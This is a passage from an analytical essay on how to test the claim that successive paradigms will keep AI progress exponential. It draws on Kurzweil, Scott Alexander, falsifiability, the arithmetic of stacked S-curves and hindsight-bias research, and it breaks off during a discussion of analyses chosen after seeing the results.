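# How to test the claim that new paradigms will keep AI progress exponential

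## The claim that each new paradigm takes over from the last, and what a test of it needs

The stacked S-curve thesis is the claim that progress in artificial intelligence will stay roughly exponential because new technical approaches, or paradigms, will replace the old ones as those level off. Training a language model to predict huge quantities of text (pretraining) is one paradigm, and training it to work through problems step by step (reasoning training) is another. People who hold the thesis usually concede that no single paradigm improves forever, but they expect a successor soon enough that the overall curve keeps climbing. The thesis matters to forecasters because anyone who accepts it can extend today's trend past the limits of today's methods. It is hard to test because a proponent can always answer a slowdown, which looks like evidence against it, by saying that the successor is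 on its way.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it is x₀ × 2^(t/d). On an ordinary graph, this curve keeps getting steeper. On a logarithmic plot, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100), it is a straight line with a slope of 1/d doublings a year. A doubling time of four months gives a slope of three doublings a year. Some published measures, such as chess ratings, already behave like logarithms, so for these a steady gain in points per year corresponds to a steady doubling time.

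An S-curve starts in much the same way but then levels off at a ceiling. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), gives the example of the total number of cases in an epidemic, which multiplies while there are plenty of people left to infect and flattens once there are few. The standard formula is the logistic curve, x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At that point, x is half of L.

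Two hypothetical quantities both start at 1. One doubles every year without limit, while the other grows at almost the same pace at first but cannot exceed 100.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Doublings of the S-curve over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 0.35 |
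| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 0.12 |

In year 3 the two curves differ by less than 7 per cent, which few measurements of technical progress could detect. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes this difficulty, in which the damping that will eventually produce the ceiling may be invisible in the early data. The S-curve reaches its inflection point after about 6.6 years, when it is growing at only half a doubling a year. On a logarithmic plot it bends from the start, so a test that counts doublings can detect a slowdown some time before the inflection point if the data are good enough.

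### What the proponents claim

The best-known version of the thesis comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that a paradigm provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and that a paradigm shift then "enables exponential growth to continue". He treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a single S-curve. Using his own data on computer speed per dollar, he counted it as the fifth paradigm in a series that began with electromechanical calculators. He attributed the continued growth to feedback, in which each stage of a technology supplies better tools for building the next, and people put more resources into the technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

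Kurzweil proposed another mechanism in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that the pressure to find a new paradigm increases as the limits of the current one come into view. He had also told an *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY SYMPOSIUM* (2000) that at least twenty paradigms were candidates to take over from Moore's law, though nobody could necessarily tell in advance which would prevail.

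This mix of confidence about the outcome and agnosticism about the route is older than Kurzweil's essay. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find it in the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the process leading to a technological singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important". They also note that each S-curve in Kurzweil's cascade is steeper than those before it, so he is claiming more than that a steady trend will continue.

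Alexander's version is narrower and more specific about timing. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he addresses people who believe large language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and infer that AGI must be far away. He replies that laboratories have no reason to risk a new paradigm while more computing power still improves results under the present one. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals "they already have lying around". Scaling would then resume from where it had stopped, "going at the same rate".

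Alexander gives two reasons why the delay should be short. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and the release of ChatGPT, but laboratories spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. And as a field gets harder, it usually attracts more researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. These are decent reasons to expect a short interruption, but not much reason to expect progress to return to its old rate afterwards. For that, he relies on the past pattern, in which new paradigms let scaling continue. His own list of landmarks shows that this pattern has been irregular, with 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron (1967) and modern deep learning (2010), seven from there to the transformer, and two between chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason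 at length before they answer (2024).

If, as he argues, laboratories don't pursue new paradigms while the old one works, the lack of an obvious successor today is not evidence against his claim. The claim can be tested only once a slowdown has begun.

### The length of the flat parts

In an exchange on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Lizka defended people who extrapolate a rising curve without knowing why it rises (*All of Lizka's Comments + Replies*). She described a typical dispute in which one side points to a curve and the other answers that whatever drives it has a limit. The second side turns out to be right about that driver, but then something unexpected takes over, and the quantity people cared about keeps rising roughly along the naive extrapolation. She allowed for exceptions, since the spread of a disease does level off and nobody should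 expect a growing baby to weigh trillions of pounds by the age of ten.

A commenter called titotal asked why every new development should arrive at exactly the right time to keep the overall curve exponential. titotal wrote that Lizka's view predicts a series of S-curves but not how long the flat periods between them will last. As a counterexample, titotal cited the AI winters, periods when funding and interest in the field fell sharply, and said they had lasted for decades.

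Another participant doubted that the winters had broken any trend of the kind Lizka meant, since they are hard to see in a graph of computer chess performance. The same reply gave the usual dates, 1974–80 and 1987–2000, so neither winter lasted two decades. The correction is fair but limited. Titotal had not named a measure on which the winters should appear, and the reply chose one afterwards. Chess programs could also improve with faster hardware, regardless of research budgets. A graph of machine translation or commercial expert systems might have looked different. And if the winters did flatten some measure of general capability, six and thirteen years are still much longer than Alexander's few months.

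Lizka answered that she had never meant an exact exponential. She argued that people who name the drivers of a trend and then ask how long each can last often overestimate the obstacles to the thing they care about. The drivers they can identify are only part of the cause, and it is hard to imagine in one period how the next will make its progress. She cited a similar argument in *The Bypass Principle*, by the technologist Eric Drexler, that AI applications will spread by going around obstacles as well as by overcoming them. An assessment that counts only what is visible will be too pessimistic, because it includes the obstacles but misses the ways around them.

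This is a good reason not to treat "this driver will run out" as equivalent to "progress will stop". But if nobody can yet describe the successor, nobody can say when it will arrive either. Eli Rose, another commenter, accepted that past trends deserve some weight in a forecast and asked how much, and for which class of trends extrapolation had performed well. Rose pointed out that an observer in 2009 who relied heavily on the earlier growth of the Spanish economy might have mispredicted the next ten years. Lizka referred readers to a comment by Gregory Lewis, who thought it a very safe bet that almost any trend levels off somewhere, but extremely hard to call the inflection point before it has passed. If Lewis is right, neither side can tell from the curve when the next flat part will start or how long it will last.

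### Three strengths of the thesis

Such exchanges are difficult partly because "the trend will continue" can mean at least three different things. Suppose a measure doubles every year, reaches 64 in year 6, and then stays flat for two years. The old trend would have taken it to 256 by year 8 and 4,096 by year 12.

The weakest reading is that growth resumes some day. Any later rise satisfies it, even one doubling in the following twenty years.

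A stronger reading is that growth resumes at the old slope. From year 8 the measure again doubles every year, reaching 1,024 in year 12. It stays a factor of four below the old line, so it reaches each new level two years later than the old line would have.

On the strongest reading, the measure returns to the old line. To be back at 4,096 by year 12, it must double six times in four years, or average 1.5 doublings a year. If the old slope was s and the measure stood still for g years, it has to grow at s × (1 + g/T) to catch up within T years of growth resuming. The new paradigm must therefore improve the measure faster than the old one did, and the required rate rises with a longer standstill or a quicker return.

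Alexander takes the middle reading in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, claiming that growth stops for some months and then resumes at the old rate from the level where it stopped. Kurzweil is committed to at least the strongest reading, because he holds that the long-run curve of computing is an exponential whose growth rate rises. Lizka's position is looser than either, since she expects the curve to continue approximately and doesn't say how much it may vary. The weakest reading is the easiest to defend, and a debater under pressure may fall back on it without noticing, but it doesn't help a forecaster who needs to know whether some level of capability will come in 2028 or 2032.

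### Why "a successor will arrive" cannot fail

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that some possible observation would show it to be false. "All swans are white" meets this requirement because one black swan would refute it. Statements that something exists do not meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist": failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there is none in another. Similarly, "a successor will arrive", with no deadline, can't be refuted by waiting, because if none has come by 2030, one may still come in 2031.

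The weakest reading of the stacked S-curve thesis may well be true, but no period of stagnation, however long, would count against it. Popper criticized an argument in physics with the same defect. Some writers, including the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, reasoned that because disorder is overwhelmingly likely but not certain to increase, the universe will almost certainly return to an ordered state by chance if one waits long enough. Popper objected that this reasoning would let people expect anything they liked with near certainty.

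A time limit gives the claim a form that can be tested. "A successor will restore the old slope by the end of 2028" covers a finite period, so an observer can wait until it ends and check. The claim should also describe what is to arrive. Popper's example was hafnium, the chemical element with atomic number 72. The bare assertion that such an element existed was no help, and attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory, so that chemists knew what to look for. For the same reason, a claim that "a new paradigm" will arrive should specify what that paradigm must accomplish.

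None of this makes the open-ended thesis meaningless. Popper thought that untestable claims could be useful and that some become testable later, as Copernicus's sun-centred system did once astronomers had worked out what to measure. He also accepted that scientists may protect a theory from an awkward result by adding a hypothesis, as long as it yields new predictions that could fail. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated its position, and found Neptune. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries, without saying which counter-revolutionary actions had preserved it or what would happen next.

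The same standard applies when progress on an AI measure slows. A proponent may object that the measure has stopped working, perhaps because the best systems already solve nearly every problem in it. The objection is honest if the proponent also names a harder measure and predicts how fast systems will keep improving on it, but without such a prediction it only postpones the test.

### Claims that come with a probability

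Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think a radical transformation through AI is inevitable from those who think it is likely. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the more cautious group because he says the outcome depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. A single outcome can't refute a claim that something is likely. If a proponent gives a quick succession of paradigms an 80 per cent chance and the succession is slow, the forecast may still have been sound, since it left a 20 per cent chance of that result.

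Evidence can still lower confidence in such a claim. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives 80 per cent to a quick view, on which half of all gaps end within one year, and 20 per cent to a slow view, on which half end within eight years. Suppose also that on both views, a gap's chance of ending in the next year does not depend on how long it has already lasted. A gap then outlasts two years in 25 per cent of cases on the quick view and in 84 per cent on the slow one. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each view by the probability of what happened on that view. The observer's confidence in the quick view therefore falls, without ever reaching zero, from 80 per cent to 69 after one year without a recovery, to 54 after two, to 26 after four and to 16 after five.

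Popper faced this problem with probability statements in general, which no finite run of observations strictly contradicts. He proposed a convention by which scientists disregard outcomes that a hypothesis makes improbable enough, and treat the hypothesis as refuted if such an outcome occurs reliably. Nobody can repeat the history of AI, so the stacked S-curve thesis needs a cruder convention, in which the parties agree on a gap so long that the quick view makes it improbable, and count even one gap of that length as a failure. The limit is partly a matter of taste, so it is better to write it down before the data arrive.

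### A metric, a slope and a maximum gap

A falsification criterion is an observation, specified in advance, that would count as the claim failing. Here it needs three parts. The tracked metric is one published measure in a named version, since publishers revise their measures. The required slope is the growth rate that the metric must sustain. The maximum gap is the longest time the metric may stay below that rate before recovering.

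Suppose the criterion is that metric M, version 1, must double at least once a year, measured over the preceding twelve months, and that no gap in this growth may last longer than eighteen months. M doubles every year until it reaches 64 in year 6. It then rises to 66 in year 7 and 68 in year 8, which is less than a twentieth of a doubling per year. By year 8 the gap has lasted two years, so the claim has failed.

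If the claim leaves out the metric, a proponent in year 8 can pick measure N, which did double in both years. With dozens of measures in circulation, there will often be one that fits. Kurzweil's reply to Lanier, published by Edge, shows how natural it can feel to switch measures. He granted that transportation was "resting at the top of an S-curve", but said that communication technology was growing exponentially and now met many of the needs that travel used to meet. He had restricted his claim of exponential growth to the processing and movement of information, so the substitution does not rescue a failed forecast. Still, the growth of communication would not tell a reader whether vehicles would go on getting faster. Kurzweil added that he expected new paradigms in transportation as well, but he gave no date.

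If the claim doesn't specify the slope, a proponent can cite an increase from 64 to 68 as continued progress. That would be correct, but almost any technology that people still work on continues to progress.

Without a maximum gap, the proponent can agree about M and the slope and simply wait for the next paradigm. Something close to this happened in the EA Forum exchange. One participant offered world population as an exponential that would not continue, and another noted that its growth had peaked some sixty years ago. Lizka replied that, on a long enough view, the slowdown might prove to be little more than a blip if humanity or something like it left the Earth, though physical limits would still apply in the end. If a sixty-year slowdown may turn out to be a blip, a test on the scale of a decade cannot count against the claim.

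The three parts also determine how strong a version of the thesis is tested. The criterion for M tests whether growth resumes at the old slope. To test whether growth returns to the old trend line, the parties would replace the required slope after a gap with a required level, such as 4,096 by year 12. To test only whether growth resumes some day, they would accept any positive slope, and the test would depend entirely on the maximum gap.

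## When a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential

A measure can keep doubling every four months as each paradigm levels off only if the next ones are large enough and arrive close enough together. Anyone who requires a particular growth rate is therefore also making a claim about the size and spacing of new paradigms. The arithmetic linking the three is short, and differs slightly depending on whether new paradigms add to what came before or multiply it.

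### Adding the curves together

Suppose a measure is the sum of many S-curves, one for each paradigm. The paradigms start D months apart, each has a ceiling R times as high as the one before, and the curves otherwise have the same shape. If S is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, the total at time t is

F(t) = … + (1/R) × S(t + D) + S(t) + R × S(t − D) + R² × S(t − 2D) + …

Now move forward by D months. Every paradigm is at the stage its predecessor had reached D months earlier, but with a ceiling R times as high. Each term in the sum is therefore R times the term that used to stand in its place, and so

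F(t + D) = R × F(t).

After n spacings of D months each, the total has grown by a factor of Rⁿ. Its natural logarithm rises by ln(R) per spacing, so the long-run growth rate is ln(R)/D per month. This equals log₂(R)/D doublings per month, or a doubling time of D/log₂(R) months.

The total grows exponentially only because the model assumes that the ceilings grow by a constant factor, R. If R is 1, each paradigm adds the same amount as the last, so the total grows linearly and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, use a similar additive formula for the history of AI, but they let every wave have its own ceiling, midpoint and width. With that much freedom, the sum can follow an exponential, a straight line or a plateau, depending on the fitted values. They fitted the formula to cumulative counts of notable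 AI systems and of research papers, so their curves describe the volume of activity in the field and give little information about what the systems could do.

Of the three quantities, slope, spacing and step (the factor R), any two determine the third. For a measure that doubles every four months, the required steps are:

| Spacing between paradigms | Doublings each successor must bring | Rise in the ceiling (R) |
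|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 9 | 512-fold |
| 48 months | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| 60 months | 15 | 32,768-fold |

A proponent who expects a new paradigm every three years and a doubling every four months must therefore expect each new paradigm to raise the ceiling about 500-fold. The required increase grows very quickly with the time between paradigms. Scott Alexander's list of landmarks has seven years between modern deep learning and the transformer. At the same doubling rate, a seven-year gap would require 21 doublings, or a factor of about two million.

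### A smooth line or a staircase

The relation F(t + D) = R × F(t) compares only moments exactly one spacing apart. Between those moments, the measure might climb steadily, or stay flat for two years and then rise sharply.

Physicists face the same question when they study structures that repeat at fixed steps of magnification. Sornette (1998), in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, illustrates this with the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Magnifying the set by a factor of three reveals twice as many pieces, but magnifying it by only one and a half reveals no new ones. On average, the number of pieces grows as the magnification raised to the power ln(2)/ln(3), with a regular ripple around that average. The sum of S-curves has the same structure, with time in place of the logarithm of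 magnification. It equals the steady exponential R^(t/D) multiplied by a ripple that repeats every D months.

The ripple's strength depends on the shape of the repeated piece. Gluzman and Sornette's *Log-periodic route to fractal functions* splits the ripple into waves of shorter and shorter period and calculates how quickly they weaken for different shapes. When the repeated piece is a sudden jump, the nth wave is about 1/n as strong as the first, and the waves add up to a staircase. For the function x/(1 + x), which becomes the logistic curve when x grows exponentially with time, the strength of the waves falls exponentially with n, so the line is much smoother.

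For logistic curves, then, the outcome depends on the width of each curve relative to the spacing. Levinson, in *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, notes that students of technology diffusion usually measure width as the time a curve takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. On a logistic curve this is about 4.4w, where w is the time in which the young curve grows by a factor of e (2.718…), or 1/k in the formula given earlier. Levinson also discusses a convention that runs from 21 to 79 per cent. It gives a width 40 per cent smaller for the same curve, so any claim about width needs a stated convention.

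If the S-curves are spaced 36 months apart and each brings a 512-fold increase, the average doubling time is four months. The width of each curve then changes the path as follows.

| Width of each curve (10 to 90 per cent) | Doubling time at the fastest moment | Doubling time at the slowest moment | Months in every 36 with growth below half the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 months | growth practically stops | 22 |
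| 12 months | 2.1 months | 32 months | 12.5 |
| 18 months | 3.1 months | 6.5 months | 0 |
| 24 months | 3.9 months | 4.1 months | 0 |

All four rows describe the same long-run exponential, with every successor arriving on time. Yet in the top row, the measure would barely move for most of two years in every three. This partly answers titotal's objection about the flat periods, because their length can be calculated from the width, the step and the spacing. However, proponents seldom state any of these.

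The bottom row is close to a limit, because each new paradigm's early growth has to outpace the overall trend. If the curves were wider than about 25 months, a young paradigm would take more than four months to double, which is slower than the trend. Going back in time along its curve, it would shrink more slowly than the trend, so paradigms further in the future would contribute more to the present than nearer ones, and the sum would be infinite. Gluzman and Sornette state the corresponding restriction for x/(1 + x), whose repeated sum works only for exponents between 0 and 1.

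Even the 24-month row is hard to take literally, because when the current paradigm is at its inflection point, more than four fifths of the measure comes from paradigms that have not yet reached theirs. Added curves therefore form a nearly perfect line only if many later paradigms already contribute while they are immature. The 18-month row, in which the doubling time varies between about 3 and 6.5 months, is a more natural picture of new paradigms successfully replacing old ones.

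### A successor that comes late

Now suppose one successor arrives after 60 months instead of 36 but still raises the measure 512-fold. The measure doubles nine times in those 60 months, so its average doubling time is 6.7 months instead of four.

The observed gap can differ in length from the delay. In the 18-month row of the table, growth never falls below half the average slope if successors arrive on time. If one successor and all those after it arrive 24 months late, growth stays below that level for about 29 months. Growth is slow at the top of the old curve and the bottom of the new one, and the delay reduces the overlap that had made up for this.

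Whether the stacked S-curve thesis survives this interruption depends on how one reads it. If later successors again come every 36 months with the same step, the slope returns to one doubling every four months, which satisfies Alexander's version of the claim, provided it allows an interruption that long. But by month 60 the measure has doubled only nine times, short of the 15 doublings needed to stay on its old line, and it remains six doublings, a factor of 64, below that line from then on.

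To return to the line by month 60, the late successor must itself bring all 15 doublings, raising the ceiling about 33,000-fold instead of 512-fold. By the earlier catch-up formula, that means five doublings a year instead of three during the 36 months of recovery. The additive model doesn't make a late paradigm larger than one that arrives on time, so a proponent who expects a return to the line needs a separate reason to expect an unusually big step, such as ideas accumulating while nobody has a use for them.

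Averages over long periods can hide such a delay. If ten successive paradigms bring nine doublings each and one of them comes 24 months late, the average doubling time over the 32 years is about 4.3 months. A test based on that average would barely detect the delay, while a test based on the level would detect it immediately and continue to do so.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Adding S-curves makes sense when a new technique replaces the old one, as one kind of computing hardware replaces another. It fits less well when the new technique improves what the old one produced. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that reasoning training improves on pretraining in this way, because it needs a strong pretrained model to start from and makes that model much more useful. They therefore model overall capability as a product of S-curves.

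Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the simplest such product. It has a fixed number of factors, n (the paper writes k), whose inflection points lie at equal intervals α:

f(t) = σ(t − α) × σ(t − 2α) × … × σ(t − nα), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

One unit of time is how long a young factor takes to grow e-fold. α must be at least 2 so that the curves are reasonably far apart.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rate of ln f is the sum of the growth rates of the factors. Each factor contributes 1 − σ(t − iα), which is close to 1 long before the factor's inflection point, exactly one half at that point, and close to 0 long after. At the start all the factors are growing, so the rate is about n. Once the first has saturated, the rate is about n − 1, then n − 2, and so on down to zero.

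The theorem turns this into bounds. For t ≤ 0, f lies between one fifth of C × e^(nt) and the whole of it, where C is a constant. From the last inflection point onwards, f lies between 1/4 and 1 for ever. In the middle phase it behaves roughly like

f(t) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (n − t/α)²).

The exponent is a parabola that flattens out as t approaches nα. With four factors spaced three units apart, the numbers are:

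| Period | Factors yet to reach their inflection points at the start | Growth of the product over the period | Average growth rate of ln f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 4 | about 81,000-fold | 3.8 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | about 7,700-fold | 3.0 |
| 6 to 9 | 2 | about 400-fold | 2.0 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | about 21-fold | 1.0 |
| 12 to 15 | 0 | 2-fold | 0.2 |

Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential growth in which the base of the exponent decays. On a logarithmic plot, the line bends downwards throughout that phase. In this model, the slope falls even while new paradigms are still arriving. Counting doublings would reveal the slowdown three inflection points before the plateau.

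The decline happens because every factor in the product grows from the beginning, including those that stand for techniques nobody has invented yet. In the first row of the table, four techniques drive progress at once, and nothing new replaces them as they saturate. This is an odd way to model the history of AI, because reasoning training can hardly have multiplied the abilities of systems built years before anyone used it.

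The regression in the same paper avoids the problem. Its reasoning factor is 1 + γ₂ × r, where r is the quality of the model's reasoning and γ₂ is a fitted constant. For a model without reasoning training, the factor is 1 and leaves capability unchanged. Suppose every factor started at 1 and rose to R. Each new paradigm would eventually multiply the total by R, and if paradigms arrived at a constant interval D, then f(t + D) = R × f(t). This is the same relation as in the additive case, with the same slope, ln(R)/D. Multiplying the factors therefore does not in itself slow growth, and the requirement of 512-fold steps every 36 months still applies.

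The final plateau comes from fixing the number of factors at n, not from multiplying them. With n fixed, growth must end soon after the nth inflection point, with or without floors, just as a sum of n logistic curves must level off at the sum of their ceilings. The theorem's product can't be extended to an endless supply of paradigms, because the infinitely many factors still to come would all be close to zero, making the whole product zero.

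Theorem 3.1 thus shows what happens if breakthroughs stop, and cannot show that they will. Ge and colleagues say much the same themselves: under their model exponential progress ends "if breakthroughs stop happening", and whether another advance on the scale of reasoning is coming is a question for people who know the field. They also concede that nobody has validated the multiplicative assumption. (They went on to fit a two-factor version to measured capabilities, which is a separate claim with its own dates.)

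The additive forecast by Jin and colleagues has the same gap. They put the fastest point of the current wave at around 2024, expect deep learning to decline around 2035–2040 if no fundamental innovation emerges, and conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. That conclusion depends on no further wave coming, which their formula assumes by fixing the number of waves. The formula therefore can't answer the question Alexander asks in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which is how long researchers will keep finding ways past shortages of training data. The mathematics doesn't answer it for proponents of the stacked S-curve thesis either, because an endless series of curves with growing ceilings assumes the supply of breakthroughs that is in dispute.

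### How often successors must come, and how large they must be

New paradigms will not arrive at equal intervals or be equal in size, but the thesis can still hold. Over any long stretch, the average slope is the total number of doublings the successors bring, divided by the total time between them. For example, three successors that bring nine doublings each after 24, 36 and 48 months give 27 doublings in 108 months, or one every four months. A test should therefore allow some irregularity, but it should not let a proponent cite the frequency of new paradigms without their size, or one very large advance without the years that preceded it. Ten new techniques in three years would fall short if together they brought only five doublings, because one doubling every four months requires nine.

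Kurzweil's version of the claim is harder to satisfy because he expects the growth rate itself to rise. New paradigms must then bring larger gains or arrive at shorter intervals. If each one brings nine doublings, they must arrive every 18 months instead of every 36 for the doubling time to fall from four months to two.

On an index that behaves like a logarithm, each multiplication of the underlying quantity by the same factor adds the same number of points. If the index is supposed to gain 15 points a year and a new paradigm arrives every three years, each paradigm must add 45 points. A paradigm that added 30 would be a real advance, but the index would gain only 10 points a year, a third less than required.

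A step is hard to measure directly because the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from its early part. Counting doublings of the tracked metric avoids this problem, but the result depends on the length of the window. In the example with 12-month widths, the slowest twelve months contain only 0.7 of a doubling, even though the long-run average is three a year and no successor is late. Any window of exactly 36 months contains nine doublings, whatever the width of the curves. A test with a window shorter than the spacing between curves can therefore reject the thesis because of normal variation in the growth rate, unless the required slope or the maximum gap allows for it.

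That also sets a lower limit for the maximum gap. If the parties expect narrow curves, like those in the 6-month row, and count any growth below half the average slope as part of a gap, they must allow gaps of at least 22 months, because the thesis predicts them. If they expect an almost straight line, even a gap of a few months at that threshold is evidence against the succession they expected. A proponent who cites the smoothness of the past trend as support for the thesis cannot consistently call a two-year halt in growth normal, unless the curves have since become narrower or the spacing longer.

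## Experiments on hindsight, and why curves joined afterwards prove little

Much of the support for the stacked S-curve thesis is historical, since a new paradigm does seem to have appeared whenever an old one began to level off. But everyone who makes that judgement already knows which paradigms succeeded. Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome changes how predictable people think it was. Other researchers have measured what happens when analysts choose their methods after seeing the results.

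### Judging an outcome already known

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, with four possible outcomes. The events were the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two patients in therapy. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended, which was false for three of the four. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

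About 370 students took part, some of them judging two events. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21 and 38 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons, students who had heard of an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

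The ending students were told also changed which facts they considered relevant. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students told that the British had won gave 5.8 to the detail that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. Those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, close to the 4.3 from students told no ending. People looking back at a technology may similarly see an obscure early paper as important because a successful paradigm later grew out of it.

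Two further experiments tested whether people can set aside their knowledge of an outcome. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and instructed them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who had not been told the outcome, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points.

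### Misremembered predictions

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people who had made their own forecasts and so had something definite to remember. Students estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, fifteen of his visit to the Soviet Union, or both sets. They judged, for example, how likely it was that Nixon would meet Mao, or that the two superpowers would agree on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after each trip, the researchers asked them without warning to recall their estimates, and then to mark which events they thought had happened.

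In a pooled analysis of 116 students, about three quarters of those whose memories leaned in either direction remembered giving events they believed had occurred higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after longer delays, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For events they believed had not occurred, only 57 per cent remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. If the same asymmetry holds for technology, people will overrate how clearly they foresaw the paradigms that arrived, but will not similarly understate their earlier hopes for those that failed.

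The students' original forecasts contained more surprises than the forecasts they remembered making. Students believed that a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered thinking unlikely had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that such forecasters lose a reason to change their methods, because they no longer notice how often those methods failed. The percentages are rough because only about half the original participants were present for the second questionnaire, and postal replies made up only part of the loss.

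### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If estimates follow a bell curve, an average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Effects were larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, which are closer to the history of technology. Attempts to reduce the bias had no measurable success.

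*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on the size of the effect, although the earlier one called it small and less worrying than the literature assumed. Both averages may be too high because of the selective publication of positive results. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine* (Bartoš and Maier, 2024) examined over 68,000 meta-analyses and found that this selection distorts those in psychology more than those in medicine.

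Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know, have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people in a very close replication and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the effect as 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, published their plan in advance, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons found an effect of 0.12, but the printed interval of 0.07 to 0.37 is lopsided enough to suggest a misprint. The FORRT catalogue lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but its topic is so close to Seda and colleagues' that it may belong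 to the same project.

These results make a modest average effect more likely than none, but its size in any particular population is uncertain. It is also uncertain how well they apply to stacked S-curves, because none of the experiments described here gave technology forecasters a trend plot and asked how predictable its course had been. A direct test could show one group of forecasters a measure of AI capability up to 2017 and another group the same measure up to the present, then ask both how likely continued growth had looked in 2017.

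The experiments also don't show that people who find past paradigm shifts obvious will be overconfident about the next one. *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (Silverstein, 2025), a dissertation that set out to test this effect, said that psychologists had long speculated about it but, to Silverstein's knowledge, had produced no empirical evidence. The experiments give a reason to distrust the feeling that each paradigm shift was bound to happen, but they cannot show that any particular forecast is too high.

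Careful reading of the history may not remove the problem, because historians also knew the outcome. Meuer (2022) reported hindsight bias in written work such as Wikipedia articles as well as in individual judgement, and studied its causes in 40 real articles and in three experiments with 720 people. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the literature his paper started, concluded that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct past perspectives might have some. An old forecast that includes its date and reasons is one way to help them do so.

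### Analyses chosen after the results

Flexible analysis can mislead even someone with a perfect memory. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr described a practice he called HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. A researcher notices a pattern, forms a hypothesis to match it, and reports the hypothesis as if it had come first. The data cannot count against the hypothesis, because the researcher made it to fit them.

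Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that choices which would each look reasonable in a published paper can together produce a high rate of false positives. They generated thousands of random datasets with no real effect and tested them at a threshold that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. They then simulated a researcher who could choose between two related outcome measures, add participants after a disappointing first test, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Any one of these options raised the false-positive rate to between 8 and 13 per cent, and all four together raised it to 61 per cent.

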